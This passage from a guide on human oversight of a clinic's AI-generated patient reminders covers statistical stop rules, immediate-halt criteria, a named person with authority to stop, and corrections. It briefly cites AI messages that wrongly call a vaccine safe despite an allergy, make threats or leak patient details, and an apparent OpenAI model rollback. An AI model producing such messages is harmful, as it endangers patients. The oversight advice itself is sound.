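Before it sends anything, the clinic should decide what would make it stop. Once a campaign is under way, the people running it have targets to meet and will be tempted to explain away each problem.

Suppose the clinic has accepted that about 0.5% of its messages may have minor faults, and its raters read 50 messages a day for 20 days. A rule for stopping the campaign has to balance needless interruptions against letting a real problem continue. The table compares three possible rules.

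| Stop if a day's 50 messages include | Chance of a needless stop in 20 days, if the rate stays at 0.5% | Chance of stopping on the first day, if the rate rises to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more failures | 41% | 72% |
| 3 or more failures | 4% | 46% |
| 4 or more failures | 0.2% | 24% |

The middle rule looks reasonable for minor faults. If the fault rate rose to 5%, the rule would stop the campaign within three days 84% of the time, but about 500 faulty messages would go out on each of those days. To reduce this number, the clinic could have raters read most of each day's sample from the stored messages before the batch goes out, then check a few more from the delivery log afterwards.

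A single confirmed message that could seriously hurt someone should stop the campaign at once. Examples are a message that tells a patient the vaccine is safe despite a recorded allergy, one that makes a threat, and one that discloses another patient's details. A credible objection that fits none of the categories should at least pause the next batch until someone has investigated it.

The rule needs to name a person who can stop the campaign without asking permission, and a deputy for weekends. That person shouldn't be responsible for the vaccination target. The Zurich ethics committee could only give advice, and OpenAI's testers could raise doubts but didn't have the final say.

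The clinic also needs something safe to send in the meantime. OpenAI edited its system prompt on a Sunday night because hundreds of millions of people were still using the model. A clinic can avoid that rush by sending the fixed reminder its staff have already approved while it fully screens the revised prompt.

After stopping the prompt, the clinic should use its log to find patients who have already received a faulty message and send each one a correction written by a person, starting with those who could come to harm. For a mistake about walk-in hours, it is enough to write, "Our message on Tuesday said you could walk in on Saturday. You need an appointment, and you can book one on this number." A nurse should telephone anyone who received dangerous medical advice.
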